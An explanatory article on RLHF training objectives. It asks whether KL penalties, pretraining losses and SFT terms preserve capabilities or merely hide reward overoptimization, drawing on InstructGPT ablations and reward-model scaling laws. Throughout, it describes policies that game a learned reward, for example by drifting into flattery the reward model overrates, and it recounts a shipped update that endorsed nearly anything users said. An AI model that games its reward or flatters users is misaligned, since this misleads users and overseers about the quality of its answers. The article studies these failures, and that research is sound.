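# Whether auxiliary losses in RLHF preserve capabilities or hide reward overoptimization

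## The RLHF objective and the two failures its extra terms are meant to prevent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Pretraining, the first phase of training, teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text plausibly, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. RLHF shifts the model toward answers that people rate highly. Since people cannot grade every answer produced during training, developers train a second network to predict the grades, and then train the language model to produce answers with higher predicted grades.

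The predictions contain errors, so developers rarely maximize the predicted grade alone. They add other terms to the objective, called auxiliary losses, that keep the model close to an earlier version of itself or to some body of text. Researchers disagree about what these terms accomplish.

Much of the later literature starts from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3 and that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and leading models now go through many rounds of this process. The InstructGPT objective is still the best place to begin because its formula contains two of the disputed terms.

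### Three stages of training

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, some their own and some from customers of OpenAI's API. The developers trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers token by token, using about 13,000 training prompts. The resulting model answers questions instead of continuing them. A frozen copy serves as the reference model from here on.

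The next stage produces the reward model. For each prompt a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, and every ranking breaks down into pairs with a preferred and a rejected response. The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. To connect numbers with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

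$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' demonstrations score zero on average.

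In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses. It receives one of about 31,000 prompts and generates a response, the reward model scores the whole response, and the episode ends. A policy-gradient algorithm then changes the weights so that responses with better scores than expected become more probable and the others less so. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which clips its updates, so once a token's probability has moved more than 20 percent in the favoured direction from its value under the policy that generated the batch, moving it further no longer improves the objective. This implicitly limits the size of each step, but only relative to a very recent version of the policy, so many small steps can still take the policy far from where it started. Gao, Schulman and Hilton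 (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that clipping slows this drift as a side effect.

### The combined objective

With both extra terms in place, InstructGPT's training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{RL}},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi(z)\right]$$

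Here $\pi$ denotes the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, $D_{\text{RL}}$ the set of prompts for reinforcement learning, $z$ a passage of pretraining text, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average.

The first bracket applies to responses that the policy writes to the RL prompts. The reward model scores each response, and the log-ratio compares the response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. The log-ratio is multiplied by $\beta$ and subtracted from the reward as the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02 and say the penalty is meant to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model.

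The last term, the pretraining loss, uses different data altogether. The policy writes nothing. The developers draw passages from the text on which GPT-3 originally trained, eight for every RL episode, and the update makes those passages more probable as they stand. The coefficient $\gamma$ was 27.8. Ouyang and colleagues added this term for a different reason than the KL penalty: they wanted to repair falling scores on public language benchmarks. They call the models with it PPO-ptx and the models without it simply PPO. (The two coefficients multiply quantities on different scales, so 27.8 against 0.02 does not tell us which term pulls harder.)

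Because the two terms are computed on different data, each can miss a failure. If the policy is losing its ability to translate French and no RL prompt calls for French, the KL penalty will not change, because it is computed only on responses to RL prompts. The pretraining loss may not change when the policy picks up a habit of flattering users, which the reward model overrates, because that loss is computed on pretraining text rather than on responses to users. The pretraining term affects how the policy answers RL prompts only because the same weights produce both kinds of text, and the formula does not determine how large that effect is.

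### KL divergence, and the policy that the penalty leads to

The average of the log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose a user asks for an opinion of an essay and only two responses are possible. The reference model gives a candid reply with probability 0.8 and a flattering one with probability 0.2. After some training, the policy gives each with probability 0.5. The divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.8)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.2)$, or $-0.235+0.458$, which is about 0.22 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be zero if the two distributions were identical, and $\ln 5$, about 1.61, if the policy always gave the flattering reply.

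People speak of "KL distance", but it is not a true distance, because swapping the two distributions in the example gives 0.19 instead of 0.22. In the direction RLHF uses, as Lambert explains, the penalty is large where the policy puts substantial probability on text that the reference model makes unlikely. The penalty for no longer giving some kind of answer can be very small. If the reference model gives a certain kind of answer one time in a hundred, a policy that never gives it, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats.

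Summing over all possible responses is impossible in practice, so training instead samples a response from the policy, computes its log-probability under both models and takes the difference. A real response has many tokens, and their log-ratios add up, so the total can be far larger than in a two-outcome example.

With the reward and the KL penalty alone ($\gamma=0$), the best possible policy has an exact formula, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work:

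$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. For the other responses, $\beta$ sets how strongly differences in reward affect their relative probabilities.

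Let the reward model score the flattering reply 1 point above the candid one. With $\beta=1$ the optimal policy flatters 40 percent of the time, up from 20. With $\beta=0.5$ it flatters 65 percent of the time, and with $\beta=0.1$ more than 99.9 percent. (A finite training run need not reach this optimum, so the length of training matters as well as $\beta$.)

The formula does not distinguish a lead that the flattering reply deserves from one caused by a reward model error. A lead of $\delta$ multiplies the odds by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ in either case, and a larger $\beta$ weakens both kinds alike. The case for the penalty therefore depends on where the reward model makes mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reason, that the penalty keeps the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate, and add that it preserves variety in the responses. The first reason is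 good if the serious mistakes lie in strange text that the reference model would hardly ever write, but much weaker if they lie among ordinary replies, as they do in the essay example.

### The SFT term

The third kind of auxiliary loss is used mostly in methods without a separate reward model. One such method, direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy. Up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, the reward is $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the policy can learn directly from human comparisons. The loss decreases as this implicit reward for the preferred response $y_w$ increases relative to that for the rejected response $y_l$.

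Such a loss depends only on the margin between the two, and the margin can widen while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The SFT term guards against this by adding an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response,

$$-\,\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the response's length in tokens and $\alpha$ a weight. It keeps the preferred text probable in absolute terms, as Lambert puts the rationale, and not merely more probable than its rival. The data are again different. They are fixed answers from a dataset, which the policy need not have written and which, unlike pretraining text, do answer the prompts in question. So the term pulls the policy toward particular answers, and its value depends on how good those answers are.

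### Alignment tax and overoptimization

*Alignment tax* is the fall in performance on other tasks that comes with alignment training. Ouyang and colleagues use the term for their models' drops on public benchmarks, and worry that a high tax would give people a reason to prefer more capable but unaligned models. Because the term refers only to performance, it doesn't distinguish a model that has lost an ability from one that no longer displays it under the test's conditions.

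Defining overoptimization requires two notions of reward. The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximizes, usually the output of a learned reward model. The *gold reward* is whatever researchers treat as the truth in an experiment. No one has access to people's real preferences over all possible responses, so researchers substitute fresh human judgments, answers that can be checked, or, in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a larger reward model in place of the humans. *Overoptimization* is the regime in which proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way and calls it an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

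Exploitation of the reward begins earlier than that. When both rewards are on a common scale, the growth of the proxy-gold gap (proxy reward minus gold reward) measures how much of the apparent improvement is not real. Gao and colleagues consider a toy case where the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. If the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed around zero with equal variance, a response with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold reward of 1. Selecting for the proxy still improves the responses, but gold reward rises only half as fast as the proxy score. The gap grows without limit and gold reward never falls, so a policy can exploit its reward without overoptimizing it. For gold reward to fall, the proxy must have worse errors than this kind of noise.

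Usage in the field is looser than these definitions. Lambert, for instance, applies "over-optimization" to a model that has learned too much from a given reward, so that its performance outside the training distribution drops. That runs the two failures together, and the dispute over auxiliary losses can hardly be stated unless they stay apart. They concern different tasks and different comparisons. For the tax one compares performance on other tasks before and after training, and for overoptimization one compares gold with proxy reward on the kind of prompt that training used. A model can have either, both or neither:

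| | Gold reward rises with proxy reward | Gold reward falls while proxy reward rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Other tasks hold up** | Replies become more helpful, and the model translates French as well as before | Replies turn to flattery that the reward model overrates, and French translation is as good as ever |
| **Other tasks get worse** | Replies become more helpful, but French translation deteriorates | Replies decay into repeated praise, and French translation deteriorates too |

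The upper right cell is the awkward one, and there is a real case that illustrates it. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that OpenAI shipped a GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025 that endorsed nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later, even though the offline benchmarks had looked good. No one has published proxy and gold curves for that training run, so this example can only illustrate the cell.

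An auxiliary loss that restores a model's benchmark scores could move it from the lower left cell to the upper left, which fixes its only problem, or from the lower right to the upper right, which leaves the overoptimization untouched. The scores recover in both cases, so they don't show whether the term has preserved a real ability or only removed the visible symptom while the policy goes on exploiting errors in its reward. One view is that the loss of ability is real and the extra terms prevent it, as their designers intended. Another is that the terms leave the exploitation in place and make it harder to notice, because they repair the measurements that would have revealed it. A third is that the answer depends on the term, and that a well-chosen one reduces the exploitation itself.

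## The view that the extra terms preserve capabilities

The designers of the pretraining loss believed that the fall in benchmark scores reflected a real loss of capabilities. In their view, RL improved the model's responses to the prompts used in RL training but eroded abilities that those prompts seldom required. They therefore kept training the model on pretraining text to preserve those abilities.

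The claim goes back to the InstructGPT ablations, experiments that remove or vary one training component at a time. These experiments are also the best evidence for it.

### The InstructGPT ablations

Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters, running PPO at each size with the pretraining loss (PPO-ptx) and without it. Both versions kept the KL penalty. Each run lasted 256,000 episodes, and PPO-ptx added eight passages of pretraining text per episode, or about two million in total. The extra text doubled the training time, but even the 175B PPO-ptx run needed less than 2 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

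They then tested the models on public benchmarks. SQuADv2 consists of questions about a paragraph, some of which the paragraph doesn't answer. DROP requires counting or comparing figures in a passage, for example to find the second-largest age group in a town. Both use the F1 score, which measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one. The translation test uses 1,500 French sentences and the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation. In the few-shot version of each test, the prompt begins with solved examples. The 175B models scored as follows in that version:

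| Few-shot, 175B | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

The PPO model scored almost 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2. Adding the pretraining loss closed that gap completely and closed about three quarters of the gaps on DROP and translation. Without this loss, the 175B PPO model did worse on SQuADv2 and translation than even the 1.3B GPT-3, which had no RL training. It also translated worse than the 6B PPO model, but adding the loss reversed that order.

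PPO did not lower every score. On RTE, where the model decides whether one statement follows from another, few-shot accuracy rose from 61.4 percent for GPT-3 to 71.1 percent for PPO, and sentiment classification stayed at 94.4 percent. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday scenes continue, accuracy fell from 79.1 percent for GPT-3 to 75.9 percent for PPO, but PPO-ptx reached 82.0 percent, improving on GPT-3 rather than only preserving its performance. The two million extra passages are also extra training, which may explain some of the recovery on other tests as well.

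Rising next-token loss on pretraining text is another sign of damage, and it doesn't depend on the answer format a benchmark expects. This loss often rose during training when Ouyang and colleagues used four pretraining examples per episode instead of eight. The pretraining term was still on, with the same coefficient $\gamma$, but fewer passages give a noisier estimate of the gradient. The rise doesn't quite prove lost ability either, since a model that has come to expect a conversation will predict a web page less well. The term also made training more stable. At 1.3B and 6B, all runs without it diverged at learning rates above about 0.000008, and runs with it were less sensitive to the learning rate.

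### A stronger KL penalty doesn't do the same job

Ouyang and colleagues varied the two coefficients one at a time on the 1.3B model to test whether any strong enough constraint on the policy would have preserved the benchmark scores.

With $\gamma$ at 20 or more, performance on SQuADv2 and DROP recovered. The reward on validation prompts fell as $\gamma$ rose, but only slightly at well-chosen values, and a setting of 27.8 worked at all three model sizes. Because the sweep was evaluated on these same two benchmarks, their recovery partly reflects tuning. Translation is a more independent test, and the recovery on it was large but incomplete.

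With $\gamma$ set to zero, raising the KL coefficient $\beta$ as far as 2.0, a hundred times its default, never fully restored the two scores. The heavily penalized policy was still worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, and its validation reward, which RL was meant to raise, dropped a great deal.

The choice of reference model does not seem to explain this. If the reference were the model from which RL starts, even a very large $\beta$ could only hold the policy there, and any damage from supervised fine-tuning would remain. In this sweep, however, the reference was pretrained GPT-3, which has no such damage, and Ouyang and colleagues report similar results with either reference.

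That leaves the text on which the penalty is computed. A large $\beta$ pulls the policy toward GPT-3 on responses to customers' prompts. Those prompts were over 96 percent English, and nearly half asked the model to generate text such as a story. Only 2.6 percent asked it to answer questions from a supplied text, the category closest to SQuADv2. A policy can match GPT-3 closely on responses to these prompts and still differ from it on French sentences or on paragraphs followed by questions, because the penalty is computed only on the responses to customers' prompts. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining distribution is critical for keeping the pretrained model's capabilities.

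The sweeps don't quite establish that, because the two terms differ in form as well as in text. For fixed data, as Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, point out, a next-token loss equals a KL divergence plus a constant:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}[\log\pi(z)]=D_{\text{KL}}(D_{\text{pretrain}}\,\|\,\pi)+\text{constant}$$

Apart from the entropy of the text, which the policy can't change, the pretraining loss is itself a kind of KL penalty, with the policy in second place rather than first as in the usual penalty. The order matters for abilities that come up rarely. Suppose one passage in a hundred is French, and the policy comes to assign French a probability of one in a million while the relative probabilities of everything else stay the same. The pretraining loss rises by about 0.08 nats. If French disappeared altogether,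 the pretraining loss would be infinite, but a divergence with the policy in first place would still be only about 0.01 nats. Perhaps the pretraining loss succeeded because it penalizes omissions, and the choice of text mattered less than it seemed.

Computing the ordinary kind of KL penalty on text that exercises the threatened capabilities would separate the two explanations. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) does something close to this. It trains a language model to act in an environment and prompts the same model to assess and refine its actions, without training it for those two tasks. As training went on, the model followed the assessing and refining prompts less and less well, until the score collapsed to zero in every run. Adding penalties on those prompts for diverging from the initial model, in the form KL(current ‖ initial) used in RLHF, stopped the collapse. This supports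 the explanation that the choice of text matters, though in a very different system, and the longer training that the penalties made possible brought little improvement in final performance.

Song and colleagues also repeated the comparison between penalty and data in a current kind of RL, training a 0.76B model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. For the data, they mixed in text from the model's midtraining corpus. Midtraining comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, and uses selected web text, mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Stronger KL penalties toward the base model slowed the rise in loss on held-out text from that corpus, but the strongest also cut mathematical performance substantially. Mixing in the text combined good mathematical performance, low held-out loss and higher scores on two tests of general and scientific knowledge, and no penalty they tried matched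 that combination. The knowledge tests deserve more weight than the held-out loss, which favours the mixture almost by construction because it is measured on the same kind of text that was mixed in.

*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that KL divergence predicts how much a model forgets, whatever the training method. If that held for InstructGPT, raising the KL coefficient $\beta$ should have reduced forgetting more than it did.

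### Human ratings of the answers

Recovering benchmark scores is worthwhile only if the answers to users don't get worse. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate responses to customers' prompts on a seven-point Likert scale, and the ratings hardly changed with the exact value of $\gamma$. PPO and PPO-ptx also won at similar rates against the 175B SFT model, except that the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. In preliminary experiments, using 32 pretraining examples per episode raised the ratings, but training took several times as long.

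So raters saw no drop in quality from the pretraining loss on the prompts that matter commercially. This is the strongest part of the case for this loss, because the ratings are a rough gold reward and come from the kind of prompt used in RL.

As $\gamma$ rose, the validation reward fell but the human ratings did not. The lost reward may have been worthless to people, in which case the term narrowed the proxy-gold gap, or a seven-point scale may be too coarse to register a small loss of quality. Finding out would require tracking proxy reward and human ratings throughout training at several values of $\gamma$, but Ouyang and colleagues compare finished models. (Gao and colleagues plotted curves of that kind with a gold reward model, but for the KL penalty.) The raters could also share errors with the reward model, which was trained on the judgments of people like them. The InstructGPT models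 often hedged when a plain answer would do, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened because contractors were instructed to reward humility and the reward model learned to do the same. Raters with the same instructions would not mark the hedging down.

The ratings did depend on $\beta$. With the pretraining loss switched on, they were best around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at $\beta=0$ and $\beta=2$. The pretraining loss therefore does not replace the KL penalty, since a policy trained without the penalty can still write answers that people dislike, even after training on two million passages of old text. This would be expected if the pretraining loss protects abilities but does little about errors in the reward, although no one has published the proxy reward for those runs alongside the ratings.

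### The loss on DROP that the term didn't repair

Without solved examples in the prompt, the results on DROP look much worse for the pretraining loss:

| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 17.68 | 13.29 | 14.70 | 14.71 |
| 6B | 19.96 | 13.23 | 12.34 | 10.64 |
| 175B | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |

At 175B, the PPO policy scores more than 14 points below GPT-3, and adding the pretraining loss recovers about two of those points. At 1.3B the loss recovers none, and at 6B the score is lower with the loss than without it.

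The 175B row suggests that most of the harm comes from supervised fine-tuning, before RL begins, because nearly 12 of the 14 points are already missing in the SFT column. RL then removes fewer than three more points, and the pretraining loss restores most of those. On this account, the term works as intended, since it was only meant to offset the drop caused by RL.

But RL didn't start from the model in the SFT column. Ouyang and colleagues trained that baseline for 16 epochs (passes over the data), although it was already overfitting after one. They started the RL runs from separate models trained for only two epochs on the demonstrations, with 10 percent pretraining data mixed in because this helped the later PPO training. These models had probably lost less capability than the baseline. The mixed-in data also means that the policies labelled plain PPO, which PPO-ptx is compared with, weren't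 entirely unprotected.

Ouyang and colleagues give no DROP score for the 175B starting model, but they describe longer PPO-ptx runs at 1.3B, with 512,000 episodes and three random seeds. In those runs, the policy began above GPT-3 on both DROP and SQuADv2 and drifted slightly below it, so the decline happened during RL, with the pretraining loss switched on. However, "slightly below" fits the few-shot scores at that size (23.89 for PPO-ptx against 25.43 for GPT-3 on DROP) better than the zero-shot ones, so I would not use those runs to explain the zero-shot decline, whose source is unknown.

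Results with examples in the prompt make the kind of loss a little clearer. Adding four example passages with answers raises the 175B PPO-ptx policy's score from 15.23 to 33.34, while GPT-3 gains fewer than eight points from the same help. The policy could evidently do most of the reasoning all along. Later studies of forgetting examine how much of the alignment tax is a change in how the model answers rather than a loss of what it can do.

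### Restoring the base model's faults

The pretraining loss makes a model's pretraining text more probable whatever that text contains. This can lower scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions (such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack). With a prompt made of sample questions and answers, an automatic judge rated 31.2 percent of the 1.3B GPT-3's answers true. The share rose to 54.6 percent with PPO but was only 29.7 percent with PPO-ptx, which adds the pretraining loss.

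Two of the benchmark's creators, Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans, pointed out that the automatic metrics overstated the PPO models' gains. But human raters also found that the smallest PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. It is the only RL-trained model for which Ouyang and colleagues report no improvement.

The larger models kept more of their gain. At 175B, the share of true answers with the same prompt was 28.4 percent for GPT-3, 75.5 for PPO and 71.2 for PPO-ptx. But even at 175B, PPO-ptx kept little of the gain when the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless certain. Its answers were then both true and informative 31.5 percent of the time, compared with 58.8 for PPO and 24.2 for GPT-3. With that instruction and no sample questions, PPO-ptx did better than PPO. No one has explained why the effect depends on the prompt in this way.

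Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that using pretraining data in RL may make undesirable behaviour more likely on some tasks if the data contains that behaviour, and they suggest filtering the data for toxic content. Popular misconceptions would be much harder to filter out because they appear in otherwise useful text.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports bias tests in which PPO-ptx, which adds a pretraining term to PPO, almost exactly matches the base model, GPT-3, when the prompt contains no instruction. Each item offers two sentences that differ, for example, in the pronoun for a mechanic. The score is the entropy of the model's choice, which is 1 bit if both sentences are equally likely. On Winogender, the 175B models scored 0.735 for GPT-3, 0.618 for PPO and 0.737 for PPO-ptx. On CrowS-Pairs, they scored 0.410, 0.326 and 0.413. Higher entropy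 indicates less bias on these tests, so the return to the base model's scores counts as an improvement. When the prompt includes an instruction to complete the text respectfully and without bias, PPO-ptx no longer matches GPT-3, scoring 0.696 against 0.796 on Winogender and 0.243 against 0.362 on CrowS-Pairs.

I suspect the policy learns to behave like GPT-3 on bare text, which resembles what the pretraining loss trains on, and keeps its RL-trained behaviour for instructions. If so, "preserve" is slightly inaccurate, because the pretraining loss restores the old behaviour, good or bad, where the input looks like pretraining text. A few-shot benchmark prompt looks much more like that text than a user's request does.

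### Pretraining and supervised data in recent training

Developers of the leading closed models seldom publish their training objectives, so open models show current practice better. *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team's technical report on a trillion-parameter model, describes a joint RL stage in which the model learns from real and synthetic environments. Two second-hand accounts add that this stage includes a term against forgetting. *kimi K2*, a page of online notes, calls it a PTX loss that preserves knowledge from pretraining. Maxim AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a vendor's article, says high-quality supervised data is mixed in to prevent degradation on tasks outside the RL loop. The two accounts disagree about the data, and so about whether the term is a pretraining loss or closer to an SFT term, but both justify it with essentially the same reason given in 2022.

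The same reasoning appears in ordinary fine-tuning. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with public post-training data. The developers added some of those data to their fine-tuning set, along with text generated by the unmodified model. Developers without access to the original data may be able to use generated text alone, since *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that such text could replace pretraining data with no loss of performance.

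Some recent research, however, finds that RL causes little of the damage such a term is meant to prevent. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that training a base model on mathematics directly with RL left its other abilities largely intact, while every recipe built around supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on them by 5 to 8 percentage points. Running the supervised loss in parallel with RL avoided that drop. The paper's explanation is that the RL signal keeps the model near its base distribution while the supervised data pull it away, the reverse of their roles in InstructGPT. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and attributes this to training on the model's own responses, not to the KL penalty.

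The extra data can also hurt performance on the task being trained. When Song and colleagues kept pretraining text in the RL phase of a 124M model learning logic puzzles, the loss on held-out pretraining text fell and general benchmarks improved slightly in most configurations, but in most comparisons the model became worse at the puzzles. In the 0.76B experiments, larger shares of midtraining text lowered first-attempt accuracy on coding problems. Removing code from the mixture made this drop smaller, at least when the share stayed constant, which again suggests that the usefulness of a supervised term depends on its text. Dropping the mixture halfway through training also improved coding, and the gains on science questions lasted even though the loss on the midtraining corpus went back up. A low loss on old text therefore doesn't always go with good performance on a given task.

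Their experiment on later learning is the best recent evidence for this view. After the mathematical RL, they trained all the 0.76B models on coding with an identical RL procedure and no added text. The models that had seen midtraining text during mathematical RL began with lower coding accuracy than the model that had received the same kind of text beforehand, but all finished with higher accuracy on both coding benchmarks. The model with the largest share of midtraining text, 5 percent, did best. An extra term that only repaired test scores would not obviously help a model learn something new. The result therefore suggests that the mixture kept something useful in the weights, although the models are small and the comparison matches the number of updates, not the total computation.

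## The view that the extra terms leave reward exploitation in place and hide it

PPO-ptx recovers benchmark scores, but its policy may still be exploiting errors in the reward. This objection to auxiliary losses has a weaker and a stronger version, and the difference between them is important.

The weak claim is that the extra terms do not reduce exploitation, meaning that proxy reward exceeds gold reward by about as much with them as without them. To test this, a researcher needs to measure both rewards in each run and compare runs with a term to runs without it. Benchmark scores are not relevant to this test.

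The strong claim is that the terms also hide the exploitation, because restoring benchmark scores removes a warning that would have led developers to stop training. For this to be true, the weak claim must be true, exploitation must lower benchmark scores, the terms must raise them again, and developers must have been ready to stop training if they saw the scores fall. Training curves cannot settle the last condition because it depends on what developers would have done.

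Lambert's description of a typical RLHF run makes the strong claim sound plausible. Training reward keeps climbing and the run looks healthy, but downstream evaluations peak and then decline. If that decline is how people detect overoptimization, a loss that keeps evaluation scores up would hide the problem. But downstream evaluations range from human ratings to reading tests, and a pretraining loss keeps scores up on only some of them.

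Nearly all the experimental evidence bears on the weak claim, and the most important experiment concerns the KL penalty.

### A reward model in place of the human judges

Since human judgments at every point of a training run would cost too much, Gao and colleagues took the 6B reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses written by the policy, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models on the rest, in sizes from 3M to 3B parameters. They dropped two smaller models that barely beat chance. They could then measure the gold score of any response at any stage of training.

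The policies were GPT-3 models, mostly with 1.2B parameters, that had undergone two epochs of supervised fine-tuning on the InstructGPT demonstrations. The researchers optimized them against the proxies with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the weights unchanged and instead samples $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger $n$ means stronger selection. The KL divergence from the initial policy is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, which is 5.9 nats for a thousand responses and 10.0 for sixty thousand.

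Afterwards, they shifted every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, scaled the gold scores to unit variance, and rescaled the proxy scores to match the gold model's actual preferences. This put the proxy and gold scores on the same scale, so they can be meaningfully compared in these experiments.

One test question is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, "A sponge" has the highest proxy score, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, the response with the highest proxy score is a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scores 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Among thirty thousand, it is a definition of a pothole, which scores 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model, better than the sponge on both. Scores on individual questions vary erratically like this, and the curves are smooth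 only when averaged over many questions.

### The two scaling laws

Gao and colleagues plotted average gold reward against $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$, the square root of the divergence from the initial policy. Gold reward rose and then fell with both methods, and two simple formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bo}n}-\beta_{\text{bo}n}\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

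These coefficients describe a fitted curve. They are unrelated to the penalty weight $\beta$ in the RLHF objective and the weight $\alpha$ on the SFT term, despite the shared letters. $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is estimated from the data, not chosen, and measures how quickly the returns from further optimization deteriorate.

For best-of-n the curve is a parabola with its peak at $d=\alpha_{\text{bo}n}/2\beta_{\text{bo}n}$. For RL, set the derivative to zero:

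$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd}=\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d-\beta_{\text{RL}}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d_{\text{peak}}=e^{\,\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1}$$

Substituting this back gives a peak gold reward of $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d_{\text{peak}}$. Beyond the peak, the RL curve descends slowly. Gold reward returns to its starting value at $e$ times the peak distance, which is about 7.4 times the peak divergence in nats, compared with four times for best-of-n.

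The exponential makes the peak very sensitive to the quality of the proxy. With illustrative values of $\alpha_{\text{RL}}=1$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}=0.5$, gold reward peaks at 1.36 when $d=2.7$, a divergence of 7.4 nats. Lowering $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises it to 1.79. The experiments used a single value of $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ for reward models of all sizes, and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ fell smoothly as they grew.

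The best-of-n law is better supported than the RL law. The researchers chose the best-of-n form from data up to $n=1000$ and then tested its predictions at $n=60{,}000$. They chose the RL form after seeing all the data, and tested only whether coefficients fitted to the early part of a run would extrapolate to the rest. The RL form also can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

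The square root has some theoretical support for small drifts. Under the closed-form optimum, when $\beta$ is large, proxy reward rises by about $\text{Var}(r)/\beta$ and the divergence is about $\text{Var}(r)/2\beta^2$, where $\text{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the reward under the reference model. The gain is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. This relationship fails for larger drifts. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the optimal policy's gain equals the penalty weight times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, and presents this as a refutation of the square-root rule. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, though the scores seemed to grow roughly linearly with $d$ when $d$ was large. Their laws for gold reward are best taken as good descriptions of one setting.

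They attribute the growing gap to two sources. Independent noise in the proxy makes the gold curve start with a shallower slope than the proxy curve. The downturn, and so most of the $\beta$ coefficients, they attribute to the policy leaving the region covered by the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls the eventual fall in true quality a "structural guarantee" for any flawed scoring system. That is too strong, since optimizing a proxy whose only flaw is independent normal noise never makes gold reward fall.

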